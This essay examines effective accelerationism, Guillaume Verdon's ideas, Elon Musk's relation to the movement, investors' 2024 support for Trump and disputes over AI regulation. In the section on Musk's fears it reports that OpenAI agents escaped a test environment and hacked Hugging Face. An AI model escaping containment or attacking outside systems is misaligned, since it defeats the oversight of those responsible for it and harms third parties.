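# Effective accelerationism, Elon Musk and the political right

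## What effective accelerationism is, and the contact between its founder and Musk

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement whose supporters want technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence, to go as fast as possible, steered by markets rather than governments. It began on Twitter in 2022 among a handful of pseudonymous engineers. Within two years, some of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley had taken up its slogans. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google, started the chip company Extropic, and posts as "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder.

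E/acc, its investor allies, Elon Musk and the Trump administration are four separate parties whose interests sometimes coincide. Several of those investors backed Donald Trump in 2024, as did Musk, who owns the platform on which the movement grew. But Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, a fear that e/acc exists largely to mock, and his documented contact with Verdon is much more limited than their similar rhetoric would suggest.

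### Origin and creed

The name was a joke at the expense of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning. Many of its members work on AI safety. Verdon and a few others had met in late-night audio rooms on Twitter and "decided to troll them a bit", he said in March 2023, according to a rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. Verdon's co-founder, who goes by bayeslord, remembers in the same transcript that five to twenty people would be talking at three or four in the morning.

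The first written statement of effective accelerationism (e/acc) came on 31 May 2022, when, according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, a user called @zestular published a newsletter defining the term. Verdon and bayeslord followed with a list of tenets on 10 July. *Effective accelerationism*, an early 2024 encyclopedia article on wiki.neonvagabond.xyz, credits the May newsletter to four pseudonymous authors: @zestular, Verdon, bayeslord and @creatine_cycle. In a post of 1 June that Know Your Meme reproduces, Verdon defined e/acc more bluntly as what happens when machine-learning engineers have had enough of "technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be AI's gatekeepers.

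Underneath the jokes is an argument from physics, which Verdon gives at length in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, an interview from December 2023. By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy (roughly, disorder) rises overall. A living thing keeps itself in order by taking in usable energy and giving off heat, which it does far more efficiently than a rock of similar mass. Verdon follows the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that life emerged because of this property. Verdon extends the idea from cells to companies and whole economies. He says that arrangements of matter that are better at capturing energy and shedding heat are exponentially more likely, so the future leans towards growth. In his account, capitalism, or the "techno-capital machine", is the present means of growth, moving resources to whatever proves useful.

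Verdon gets from there to a political programme by adding a value judgement, which he states openly: the process that produced us "is good and we should keep it going". That judgement does not follow from thermodynamics, since epidemics grow too. When Fridman worried about reducing human life to an equation, Verdon answered that people may disbelieve in gravity but still have to obey it. But if growth were as dependable as gravity, nobody would need a movement to promote it. Verdon says the tendency is only statistical and that expectations affect events. In his view, people who expect decline help to bring it about, so someone should spread optimism on purpose. This is a reasonable point about morale, but it does not depend on the physics.

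The movement measures progress by energy use, on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised for ranking civilizations. A Type I civilization, as Bryce explains, uses all the energy available on its planet, about 10^16 watts. Type II uses the whole output of its star, about 10^26 watts, and Type III that of a galaxy, about 10^36. Verdon prefers this measure to happiness or GDP because energy is physical and, in his view, hard to game. But a civilization that wasted its energy would score as high as one that used the same amount to cure diseases. The e/acc blog post that Fridman read out lists four goals: more energy, in the short term from nuclear fission; growth in population and the economy; artificial general intelligence; and transport between planets and stars.

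Verdon's argument against regulating AI is based on the value of variety. In the March 2023 conversation he cited the geneticist Ronald Fisher, whose work ties the speed at which a population adapts to how much its members differ. Verdon applies this to companies, cultures and AI models. He argues that millions of people trying out designs will find good ones sooner than "200 researchers in SF", and that a regulator who narrows the field slows the search. Bayeslord added that spreading powerful models is safer. In his view, if a few firms keep them to themselves, everyone else stays weak by comparison, and anyone who builds one for bad ends gains a large advantage. If models spread, the rest of society adapts as they improve.

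On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon described the aim as "adversarial equilibria" among competing AI developers, so that no single developer can shape what everybody believes. He also thinks safety is a goal with no stopping point, because after 99.9999 per cent somebody can always ask for another nine, and each nine is a reason for more surveillance. He concedes that variety brings "more potential for downside". That is tolerable only if the worst mistakes leave someone able to learn from them, which his opponents doubt. The movement calls people who think AI may destroy humanity "doomers", and anyone who wants to slow technology down a "decel", short for decelerationist.

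### Powerful friends

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the most important convert. In the diyhpl.us transcript, he is not yet sure that he is one. He says that the problem since the 1970s has been stagnation, that politics without growth becomes a fight over fixed shares, and that society should therefore push technology as hard as it can. He then asks whether that is e/acc, and Verdon replies, "Nailed it".

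Mollman (2023) reported in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* that by the end of 2023 Andreessen, one of the most powerful investors in technology, and Garry Tan, the head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, both had the label "e/acc" on their profiles. That October, Andreessen published the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay in praise of markets and technology. Among its "patron saints" he named Beff Jezos, an account whose emblem was a cartoon of Jeff Bezos in space.

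A month later the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruists. Verdon quickly responded by advising founders to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly" (Fortune, 2023).

Forbes revealed on 1 December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Verdon. Verdon told Fridman that reporters had compared his voice in recorded talks with his voice in Twitter's audio rooms, gone through securities filings, and contacted his investors before he confirmed it. The magazine held that his identity was a matter of public interest. Verdon, who had just reached 50,000 followers, thought that unmasking him gave the large AI companies someone to put pressure on. The article also forced his hardware company, Extropic, to announce itself, along with $14.1 million in seed funding. From then on Verdon was publicly a hardware founder as well as a polemicist,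 and he had a commercial reason to want Musk's attention, since Musk's companies buy huge amounts of AI hardware.

### What Verdon and Musk have said to each other

Verdon openly admires Musk. The wiki.neonvagabond.xyz article cites a post of his, archived on 28 December 2023, that reads "Elon is the reason I am personally a techno-optimist". Nine months earlier, in the conversation with Andreessen, he suggested that Musk bought Twitter because a pessimistic culture will never reach other planets, so a man who wants to settle Mars has to repair the culture as well as build the rockets. Verdon was guessing at the motives of someone he didn't know. When they discussed whether Musk would build an open AI model, Andreessen was able to confirm that Musk's private remarks matched his public ones.

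Verdon's best-known defence of Musk is in the Fridman interview, released on 29 December 2023. Asked about Jeff Bezos's and Musk's space companies, he volunteered that he favoured billionaires, and called their wealth "kind of a proof of stake voting". In a proof-of-stake cryptocurrency, people who pledge more coins get more say in confirming transactions. Verdon argued that people who invest well similarly earn more capital, and with it more say over the future, while politicians win office by speaking well on television. He gave Musk's spending on Mars as an example of what such people can do over decades. The analogy assumes that a fortune measures skill, and leaves out luck, inheritance and monopoly.

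A less quoted line from the same interview is better evidence about the relationship. Verdon said he would "love to talk to" Musk to understand his thinking on how AI should advance. People do not usually say this about someone they already consult, so the two had probably never had a serious conversation about AI by the end of 2023.

Posts recorded by the aggregator Digg show two later contacts. On 14 June 2026 Verdon replied to Musk about Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. On 25 June he offered to redesign X's recommendation algorithm for free.

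In each of these cases Verdon speaks to Musk or about him, and no reply from Musk is documented. Musk may still have replied, since he often answers people on X in a word or two and newspapers seldom report it. Private messages would leave no public trace. The lack of any record is stronger evidence against a working partnership, because both men would have had occasions to mention one and reporters would have had every reason to write about it.

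The larger claims about Musk fare no better.

- **Adopting the label.** The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists the technology figures whom e/acc had attracted, some of whom added it to their display names. Alongside Andreessen and Tan it has co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom. Musk is not among them.
- **Funding.** Verdon told Fridman that e/acc has "no formal org whatsoever", so there is no treasury for a donor to fill. Extropic could take Musk's money, but no available account of its finances names him as an investor.
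- **Promotion.** There is no documented endorsement. In 2023 some of the press even put Musk on the other side: a passage that Language Log's *Effective X* reprints calls e/acc a riff on effective altruism, a philosophy "touted by" Musk.

Some scholars would answer that membership is irrelevant. *Muskian Futurism*, an article in the journal tripleC, connects Musk's outlook with the neoreactionary writers who inform parts of the online far right, and suggests that such ideas gain influence because they suit the self-interest of the billionaires who endorse them. If that is right, Musk and e/acc could reach similar positions without either persuading the other, and the missing correspondence would be unsurprising.

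### The shared language of Kardashev and the stars

The resemblance between Musk's vocabulary and that of effective accelerationism became obvious in 2026. When Musk merged his AI company xAI into SpaceX that February, he described the mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun", in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). He also wrote that a million satellites working as orbital data centers would be a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", Universe Today reported. SpaceX used nearly the same words in its application to launch them, according to Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities*. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, SpaceX then declared Type II its goal, while admitting that the plan needs technologies that do not yet exist, according to *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX's IPO Documents* (Phillips,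 2026). On 14 June, the day of Verdon's Starship reply, Musk reposted another user's message about progress towards Type I, according to a feed of his account relayed by RSS Parrot (2026).

Musk could have arrived at all of this without Verdon. The Kardashev scale is one of the most cited ideas in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and anyone who reads about space is likely to come across it. It also suits a rocket company like SpaceX particularly well, because a planet receives only a tiny fraction of its star's output, so a civilization can reach Type II only by putting its collectors in space.

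To show that e/acc had influenced Musk, one would need to find him using ideas peculiar to the movement, such as the thermodynamic argument or the "techno-capital machine". The passages that journalists have quoted from the prospectus rest on a different premise. In them, expansion is a kind of insurance, because living on one planet "exposes humanity to existential" danger (Fortune, 2026). For Verdon, growth is good in itself, and life has something like a duty to spread. Musk and e/acc also differ on energy. According to Bryce, Musk said in 2024 that the Kardashev scale makes it obvious that nearly all energy will be solar, while e/acc's founding documents put fission first. This difference would matter less in the long run, because a Type II civilization runs on sunlight.

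The limited evidence of influence suggests that Musk influenced Verdon, rather than the reverse. SpaceX was twenty years old when the first e/acc newsletter appeared. In the copy of the newsletter shown on Know Your Meme, Musk's name and Twitter handle appear just above the opening line, apparently from an embedded post. Verdon has said that Musk made him an optimist. He has also linked e/acc's insult to Musk's, telling Fridman that what "Elon calls" the mind virus, e/acc calls the "decel mind virus complex".

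### A movement on Musk's platform

E/acc has no offices or membership rolls and consists mostly of accounts on X, which Musk has owned through SpaceX since February 2026. The newsletter that started the movement came out in May 2022, before he took over Twitter that October. Verdon credits the purchase with giving the movement freedom of speech. But Musk's ownership of the site doesn't mean he agrees with e/acc. Effective altruists and AI safety researchers post on X too, and anyone with an account can reply to him.

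E/acc depends on X, not the other way around. Verdon told Fridman that the information people see "is determined by algorithms", and that he and his friends had engineered their jokes to travel well through them. Whoever controls the ranking of posts on X can therefore enlarge or shrink e/acc's audience at will. This gave Verdon a reason to offer to rebuild that ranking without pay, though he may have had others. The dependence also fits poorly with e/acc's principle of many competing centers of power. In March 2023 Verdon warned against letting "doomercel" types control search, social media or chatbots, because they would then control the psyche of everyone who used them. Musk now owns a social network and a chatbot through the same company. The principle would seem to apply to him as well, but in that conversation Verdon treated Musk's purchase of Twitter as part of the solution.

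## Why allied investors backed Trump, and whether e/acc belongs to the right

On 16 July 2024, three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz endorsed him on their podcast. In the episode, *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the candidates' policies on startups, crypto, AI and tax. Marc Andreessen had supported Democrats in five presidential elections between 1996 and 2016, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. For the 2024 election, he gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The two men argued on behalf of startups, which they call "Little Tech", rather than e/acc.

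### The investors' case

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) had set out the theory behind the endorsement eleven days earlier in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They argued that successful companies try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by getting governments to write rules that newcomers cannot satisfy. In their account, protected companies stop improving, which produces the stagnation that Andreessen had complained of to Verdon in 2023, and a weaker economy can fund only a weaker military. They therefore saw a threat to startups as a threat to the country, and promised to judge politicians by their stance on startups "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues".

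Andreessen's "final straw" was the Biden Treasury's proposal to tax unrealized gains, meaning increases in the value of things people had not sold. Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* explains that people worth more than $100 million would pay 25 per cent a year on these gains. A founder who owns half of a company that investors value at $400 million is worth $200 million on paper and could owe about $50 million, but may have very little cash. Andreessen said founders would have to keep selling off their companies to pay, that talented people would take salaries at Google instead, and that venture capital would end. He also expected later governments to lower the threshold and raise the rate. But the Treasury's published proposal let people whose wealth was mostly in assets they could not readily sell defer the tax on those assets, for a charge, which greatly weakens the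 argument about forced sales. Horowitz conceded that the tax would probably not pass.

Crypto seems to have angered them most, and Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024) described it as the grievance they took most personally. They accused the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, of unlawfully trying to crush the industry with repeated lawsuits. In their agenda, they also said that regulators were pressing banks to cut off startups the regulators disliked. Biden had also vetoed a bill to make it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto, although Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had voted for it.

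The firm had a lot of money at stake, having started a $4.5 billion crypto fund in 2022. Lopatto points out in *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* that one of the SEC's largest crypto cases, against Ripple Labs, began under Trump, who called Bitcoin a scam in 2021. Hetzner adds that the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX gave regulators good reason to look harder. These points don't refute the complaint that companies had no clear rules to follow, but they make it hard to blame Biden alone.

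The investors complained that regulators were "punitively blocking" large companies from buying startups. The best argument for their position is that selling a startup is one of the main ways investors get money back to put into the next one, so fewer people will fund startups if nobody may buy them. Lopatto finds their position hard to reconcile with their attacks on Big Tech, since every such purchase makes a large company larger. Andreessen sat on Facebook's board, and the firm had invested in OpenAI, which had lobbied for AI regulation.

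Horowitz also said the firm had asked at least half a dozen times to meet Gary Gensler, the SEC's chairman, without success. He and Andreessen said that Biden and Senator Elizabeth Warren had not met them either. In a discussion published by Hendrix (2024), *Silicon Valley Leaders Cast Their Lot With Donald Trump*, the political scientist Henry Farrell said he thought the two were "genuinely, clearly quite hurt".

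The meetings they did get on AI went worse. In December 2024 Andreessen said that talks with officials that May had been "absolutely horrifying" and had played a key part in his endorsement of Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He came away believing that the government meant to control AI. On the July podcast he had claimed to be quoting an official "verbatim" when he said that the government had once made whole areas of physics secret and would do the same to any area of mathematics it thought was "leading in a bad direction".

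Horowitz gave a milder version in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). He said he told the official that restricting AI models amounts to outlawing mathematics, and that the official replied, "Yes, we can do that", citing nuclear physics in the 1940s. In this version, the official claimed that the government had this power but did not announce a plan to use it. Both accounts come from the investors, and only Andreessen's contains something like a threat.

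Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, was far more modest than that conversation. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report how they protected the model and how it did in safety tests. Andreessen predicted an "OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies big enough to comply, and Horowitz said such rules would destroy Little Tech. But according to Arati Prabhakar, Biden's chief technology adviser, no existing model was large enough to be covered. So the investors' real objection was to where the order might lead. They wanted the government to regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself, a position many people outside e/acc share.

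### What Trump offered

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order and instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" (Fortune, 2024), a phrase that contains no specific commitment. The platform was more specific on crypto, promising to end the "unlawful and un-American" crackdown and to protect people's right to mine Bitcoin and hold their own digital assets (Broadband Breakfast, *GOP 2024 Platform Talks Tech*).

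Trump had also had dinner with Andreessen and Horowitz, which Biden had not. By Horowitz's account in CryptoSlate's *Andreessen Horowitz founders break rank to endorse Trump*, Trump told them that AI "is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because otherwise China would. That February, according to Third Way's *Who Has JD Vance’s Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned?* (2024), Trump had called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". His opinion of the technology was close to that of the doomers, but competition with China brought him close to the accelerationists on what to do about it.

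Verdon wants growth for its own sake. A race with a rival power is a less dependable motive, because it can justify state control as easily as freedom. Trump's allies were already drafting an order that would cut "burdensome regulations" and launch "Manhattan Projects" for military technology, according to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024). The original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, produced much of the secret physics that had alarmed Andreessen and Horowitz when an official mentioned it.

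The investors said almost nothing about immigration. Their own agenda includes more skilled immigration, and Trump was the worse candidate for them on that subject. Lopatto reports that during his first term the refusal rate for applications for the H-1B visa, which many foreign engineers use, rose from about 13 per cent to almost 25 per cent in a year. By 2022 it was 2 per cent. Andreessen conceded on the podcast that their concerns had nothing to do with "the big issues that people care about". Promising to ignore a politician's other positions is a political choice, and in this case it meant accepting Trump's positions on deportation and much else.

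In October 2024 Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would make a "significant" donation to Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, according to *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support* (Carson and McBride, 2024). He gave friendship as the reason, and said the firm would not change its position because Harris had not yet set out her technology policy. This is some evidence that the promise to ignore party was sincere. It also suggests that Horowitz endorsed Trump for the policies he expected rather than because he had moved to the right.

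### Musk's separate road

Elon Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July, within an hour of the shooting in Butler and three days before the podcast. He was already behind a new super PAC, America PAC, which the investors Shaun Maguire and Joe Lonsdale also supported. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk planned to give $45 million a month, which he denied. Federal Election Commission filings later showed that he had spent more than $250 million on the election, most of it through America PAC. Andreessen is known to have given $4.5 million, less than a fiftieth of that total.

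In the months that followed, Musk campaigned mainly on illegal immigration, free speech, and what he saw as excessive federal spending and regulation. AI was not prominent among his reasons, and the investors' argument about it would hardly have suited him, since they wanted less government oversight of AI and he had long asked for more. But he shared their general impatience with regulators, and he also had business reasons for it, because SpaceX needs a federal licence to launch rockets.

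In Hendrix's discussion, the writer Elizabeth Spiers treats Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz as a group becoming more open about views they had always held. That may be true of their general outlook, but it doesn't explain why they backed the same candidate while disagreeing about AI, the subject that defines e/acc.

### Is e/acc a movement of the right?

Critics who call e/acc authoritarian usually begin with Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s described technology and capitalism as a single process escaping human control. The movement's "techno-capital machine" is his idea, as Andreessen acknowledged in the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which lists Land among its "patron saints". Land later became a leading neoreactionary, one of a group of writers who reject democracy. Lopatto notes that Andreessen's list also includes Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, co-author of the Fascist Manifesto,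 and Vilfredo Pareto, who argued that democracy is an illusion. Spiers pairs Land with Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger who wants a chief executive to rule the state as a monarch.

A reading list is weak evidence, since people admire writers for all sorts of reasons. The critics have a better argument about who gets to decide the pace and direction of AI. E/acc wants markets to decide, and in markets influence depends on money. Verdon has defended this openly, comparing billionaires' wealth to votes. Citizens who want AI to go more slowly have few tools except government, and e/acc wants to take that tool away. Andreessen goes further, telling The Free Press that "every society in history has been an oligarchy", including America. He answered "Both" when the interviewer, Bari Weiss, asked whether he was a turncoat or had moved from a corrupt old oligarchy to a new one.

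Defenders of e/acc can fairly reply that Verdon and Land want different futures. Farrell, who has read Land, says he finds "awesome" a dystopia in which machines devour human individuality, whereas Verdon wants more people on more planets. Yarvin's monarchy would put all power in one place, but Verdon's case against regulation depends on having many competing centers of power. Andreessen took his remark about oligarchy from the political theorist James Burnham, who held that small groups can organize and large ones cannot. A person can believe this about how societies work without wanting a dictator. All of this weakens the charge that e/acc is fascist, but it does much less to answer the point about citizens, because a hundred competing companies can ignore an electorate as easily as one can.

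The writer Nadia Asparouhova, who has followed the movement for years, thinks that asking whether e/acc belongs to the right assumes too much. In Marketplace's *Trump's election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt* (2025), she says that e/acc is "not really a coherent ideology" but an umbrella for several subcultures. They formed after the mid-2010s, when the public turned from celebrating technology companies to blaming them, and they share a pride in their work. She thinks the technology industry has always been "politically homeless" and sees government as a possible partner. Unlike the critics' account, hers explains how a joke with no organization could spread so quickly among people who had never heard of Land. She also thinks that use of the label peaked in 2024, as the confidence behind it became common.

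Asparouhova's account fits the followers better than the founders, who wrote down their tenets within weeks. She also tends to answer questions about e/acc with statements about "tech" in general, a much larger and more varied group. A loose movement can still lean one way politically, and she herself calls Trump's victory a "capstone" for these people, who felt they finally had a say.

Adherents tend to call themselves libertarian, or simply in favour of technology. Much of what they want does cut across party lines, such as nuclear power, open AI models, skilled immigration and fewer privileges for large companies. Their reaction to JD Vance, a former venture capitalist whom Trump chose as his running mate in July 2024, is a useful test of this. 404 Media's *AI Maxers Thrilled with Trump’s Vice President Pick JD Vance* found that e/acc supporters liked two of his positions. One was that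 big technology companies promote AI regulation because it protects them from competitors, which a left-wing opponent of monopoly could also believe. The other, that those companies and the government were building leftist ideology into AI, is a complaint of the right.

The libertarian label is also hard to apply to the investors, who call for a "whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies abroad and for more defence contracts for startups. A strict libertarian would want neither. Verdon's writing fits the label better than his powerful allies do.

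### Ideas, people and money

On 17 July 2024 the investor David Sacks posted a list of seventeen Trump backers, most of them from technology and finance, which Fortune (2024) reproduced. The list suggests only a small overlap between e/acc and the "tech right", the founders and investors who moved to the Republicans in these years. It includes Andreessen, who had put "e/acc" on his profile, and Eoghan McCabe of the software company Intercom, who is probably the Intercom co-founder The New Atlantis had counted among e/acc's recruits. None of the other fifteen is among the well-known users of the label. Garry Tan, who was a well-known user, is not on the list.

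Business interests explain many more of the names. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss run a crypto exchange, Kyle Samani and Tushar Jain founded a crypto fund, and Andreessen and Horowitz described themselves as the largest crypto investors in the world. Peter Thiel and Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, which sells software to the military, and Palmer Luckey founded the weapons maker Anduril. They stood to gain from a president who promised to leave crypto alone and whose allies were planning large military AI projects.

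In Hendrix's discussion, the political scientist Dave Karpf concludes that the philosophy is a "veneer" over ordinary lobbying. Farrell accepts that the Little Tech agenda is lobbying, but thinks the investors sincerely believe that entrepreneurs are the heroes of human progress and that anyone who obstructs them is an enemy. Farrell's version seems more plausible, because people with similar investments reached opposite conclusions about the election. Axios reported that crypto investors were divided, and *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump* (Mathews, 2024) described the industry's two sides as fighting openly. Something besides money must have influenced these investors, whether ideas, friendships or their opinion of Trump.

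Enthusiasm for technology did not always lead to support for Trump either. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, urged Americans to reject Trump over his character, Fortune (2024) reported. Graham is not known as an accelerationist, but Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the crypto network Ethereum, is closer to being one. In 2023 he proposed a variant called d/acc, which would speed up technologies that help people defend themselves. Lopatto reads him as arguing that a vote for Trump went against the spirit of crypto, partly because the industry depends on immigration. Andreessen Horowitz's founders endorsed Trump even though many of the firm's crypto investments were built on Ethereum.

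In 2024, e/acc and the Republicans therefore shared only a few ideas: hostility to Biden's AI order, distrust of expert regulators, and the belief that AI companies were imposing left-wing views. These were enough for an alliance with a candidate who thought AI was dangerous, but they do not show how any particular accelerationist voted, including Verdon. Sacks did not put him on his list, but that omission does not show whom Verdon supported. In his 2023 interviews, Verdon argued mostly against effective altruists, AI gatekeepers and central control, and a person with those views could have voted for either candidate or for neither.

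## Musk's fears about AI and where he parts from the movement

Elon Musk was warning the public about AI eight years before anyone called themselves an effective accelerationist. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we are summoning the demon". He already wanted some regulatory oversight. In July 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization, and that regulators should for once act before a disaster.

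Musk fears that AI will supplant people, and he quarrelled over this in 2015 with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google and then a close friend. By Musk's account, Page looked forward to digital minds taking over and called him a "specieist" for preferring humans. Musk accepted the label. The story comes mostly from Musk, who usually tells it to explain why he helped found OpenAI that December. Google already had much of the best talent in the field, and he wanted a rival that would put people first.

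### From the pause letter to "Dario is right"

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to step in if the companies refused. Fortune (2023) pointed out that this was a narrower request than the call to stop AI for which the letter is often remembered. The letter did not produce a pause. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, answered that he saw no effective way to do it without governments, because a company that paused alone would achieve nothing.

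In March 2024 Musk told the Abundance Summit, a technology conference in California, that he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of ending humanity. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance was 20 per cent. Both times he thought a good outcome was more likely. He has shown no calculation behind these figures, so they are best taken as a measure of how worried he is.

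On 26 August 2024 Musk backed SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols, be able to shut down a runaway model, report security incidents, and accept liability if their software ran out of control, according to *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024). Musk called it "a tough call" that would "make some people upset". He said he had argued for regulating AI for more than 20 years, for the same reason as any other potentially dangerous product. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

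Two years after that, on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the leading companies to leave more time between advances so they could test each model properly. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei was alarmed because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei thought that bots nobody could remove might spread across the internet within six months. An hour after the essay appeared, Musk quoted it on X and added "Dario is right".

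This surprised people in the industry. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, writes that Musk had "pointedly not joined" previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which can only refer to calls made after the 2023 letter. It is unclear how much of the plan Musk was endorsing. Amodei wants independent evaluators working inside the companies with the same access as employees, government regulation, and eventually an agreement that includes China. In an interview with the Economist that summer, quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release. He wanted competitors to spend "a week or two" testing one another's models instead.

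### Whether it matters if machines replace us

Guillaume Verdon is much closer to Page than to Musk on the question that divided the two men. He discussed it at length with the physicist Steve Hsu in a June 2026 interview, published as Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. Hsu raised the objection that, for someone attached to "this ape body", nothing could make up for the disappearance of humans. Verdon replied that evolution biases every creature towards its own survival, and that one has to take an outside view to judge fairly. He wants a "substrate-agnostic" morality, which would give a mind the same standing whether it runs on cells or silicon. He said that people talk a great deal about aligning machines with human wishes, and that he is also interested in aligning human culture with the persistence of machines.

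He told Manifold that humans who stay as they are will gradually become unfit and die out. The alternatives he sees are to change our biology quickly, perhaps with AI's guidance, or to merge with machines. He also expects purely synthetic beings with no tie to humanity, some perhaps living in "Elon's computer halo around the sun", and says he is "at peace" with all of these outcomes.

Verdon told Hsu that nobody has to leave their brain behind. He is enthusiastic about using AI to lengthen and improve human lives, and he worries that people who threaten to bomb data centers will provoke the war between humans and machines that they fear. But he treats human survival as one good outcome among several, while Musk thinks no outcome is good without it. The two men may still expect the same future. In 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence,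 the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. He added that this outcome, which he thought was bad, looked increasingly probable.

Verdon compares critics who find him insufficiently human-centred to people who scolded Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. The comparison fails because observation can settle whether Galileo was right about the Earth's position, but not whose survival a person ought to care about. Verdon has a better point when he says that our descendants will change no matter what we do. Most parents accept that their grandchildren will be strange to them, but they would still object to somebody else's children taking the house, which is closer to what Musk fears.

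### Whether governments should regulate AI

Verdon's views on government have softened a little. He told Manifold that he used to favour "pure decentralization" and now thinks some balance is needed. He argues that because very little information about a society reaches those at the top, they should use only simple controls. His model is the Federal Reserve, which steers the economy mainly by setting one interest rate. He thinks some AI regulation of that kind might be acceptable one day, but that for now "no regulation is best". He would like the Constitution to protect AI output as speech, and to protect owning AI hardware as the Second Amendment protects owning guns.

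His general complaint is that governments face too little selection pressure. A badly run company goes bankrupt, but a badly run state can last for decades and harms a great many people if it collapses. This is a fair explanation of why companies adapt faster. It applies less well to dangers borne by outsiders, because a company can impose them for years and still prosper. That was roughly Musk's argument for treating AI like any other hazardous product.

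Accelerationists and their allies fought SB 1047 hard. Hetzner reports that Marc Andreessen opposed it and that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and not a member of the movement, shared an argument that it would "essentially kill open source AI". Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them, so a duty to be able to shut a model down is hard to reconcile with open release. The objections Hetzner describes were to the bill rather than to Musk, and Verdon still admired Musk despite his support for it. In June 2026 Verdon told Manifold that Musk's pitch for SpaceX was "straight up e/acc gospel" and that he was glad to have Musk "bring balance to the force".

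Musk's more recent idea of having rivals inspect each other's models is also closer to Verdon's thinking than SB 1047 was, because both men rely on competing developers to keep one another in check. Musk said competitors "have an incentive to keep the others honest". But his scheme could let a handful of established companies delay a newcomer's product, much like the cartel Andreessen had warned of when he attacked Biden's executive order.

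### Whether anyone can slow down, or should

John Greer, who was filming the Manifold interview for a documentary, asked Verdon whether he would want China to pause too if America did. Verdon doubted it would come to that. Even if the two governments signed a deal, he said, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because the gains from continuing are too great. He argued that enforcing a real ban would require a world government with control over all computing hardware and every hobbyist in a basement, and that such a government would attract the people who most want power. He said he would rather die than see that happen, or else "move to Mars with Elon".

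Verdon is right that a permanent, worldwide ban would be very hard to police. But training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, still takes large data centers, and inspectors could monitor those without searching private homes, at least until better methods make the hardware unnecessary. His argument also does not apply to what Musk endorsed. According to Berkowitz, Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. That would not require a world government, but democracies would need to know the size of their lead, which nobody outside China can measure well.

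Verdon would oppose even a limited slowdown because he thinks caution does harm. Hsu suggested to him that the doomers would welcome as much experimentation as possible if they could only reduce the chance of a terrible result. "You can't make that trade", Verdon answered, because rare disasters and rare breakthroughs come from the same willingness to try things. This is his main disagreement with Musk. But other industries have made that trade. Airlines greatly reduced fatal crashes by testing aircraft before passengers boarded, even as they flew far more people. Verdon would have to reply that nobody knows which tests to run on AI, but that kind of ignorance is usually a reason to go carefully.

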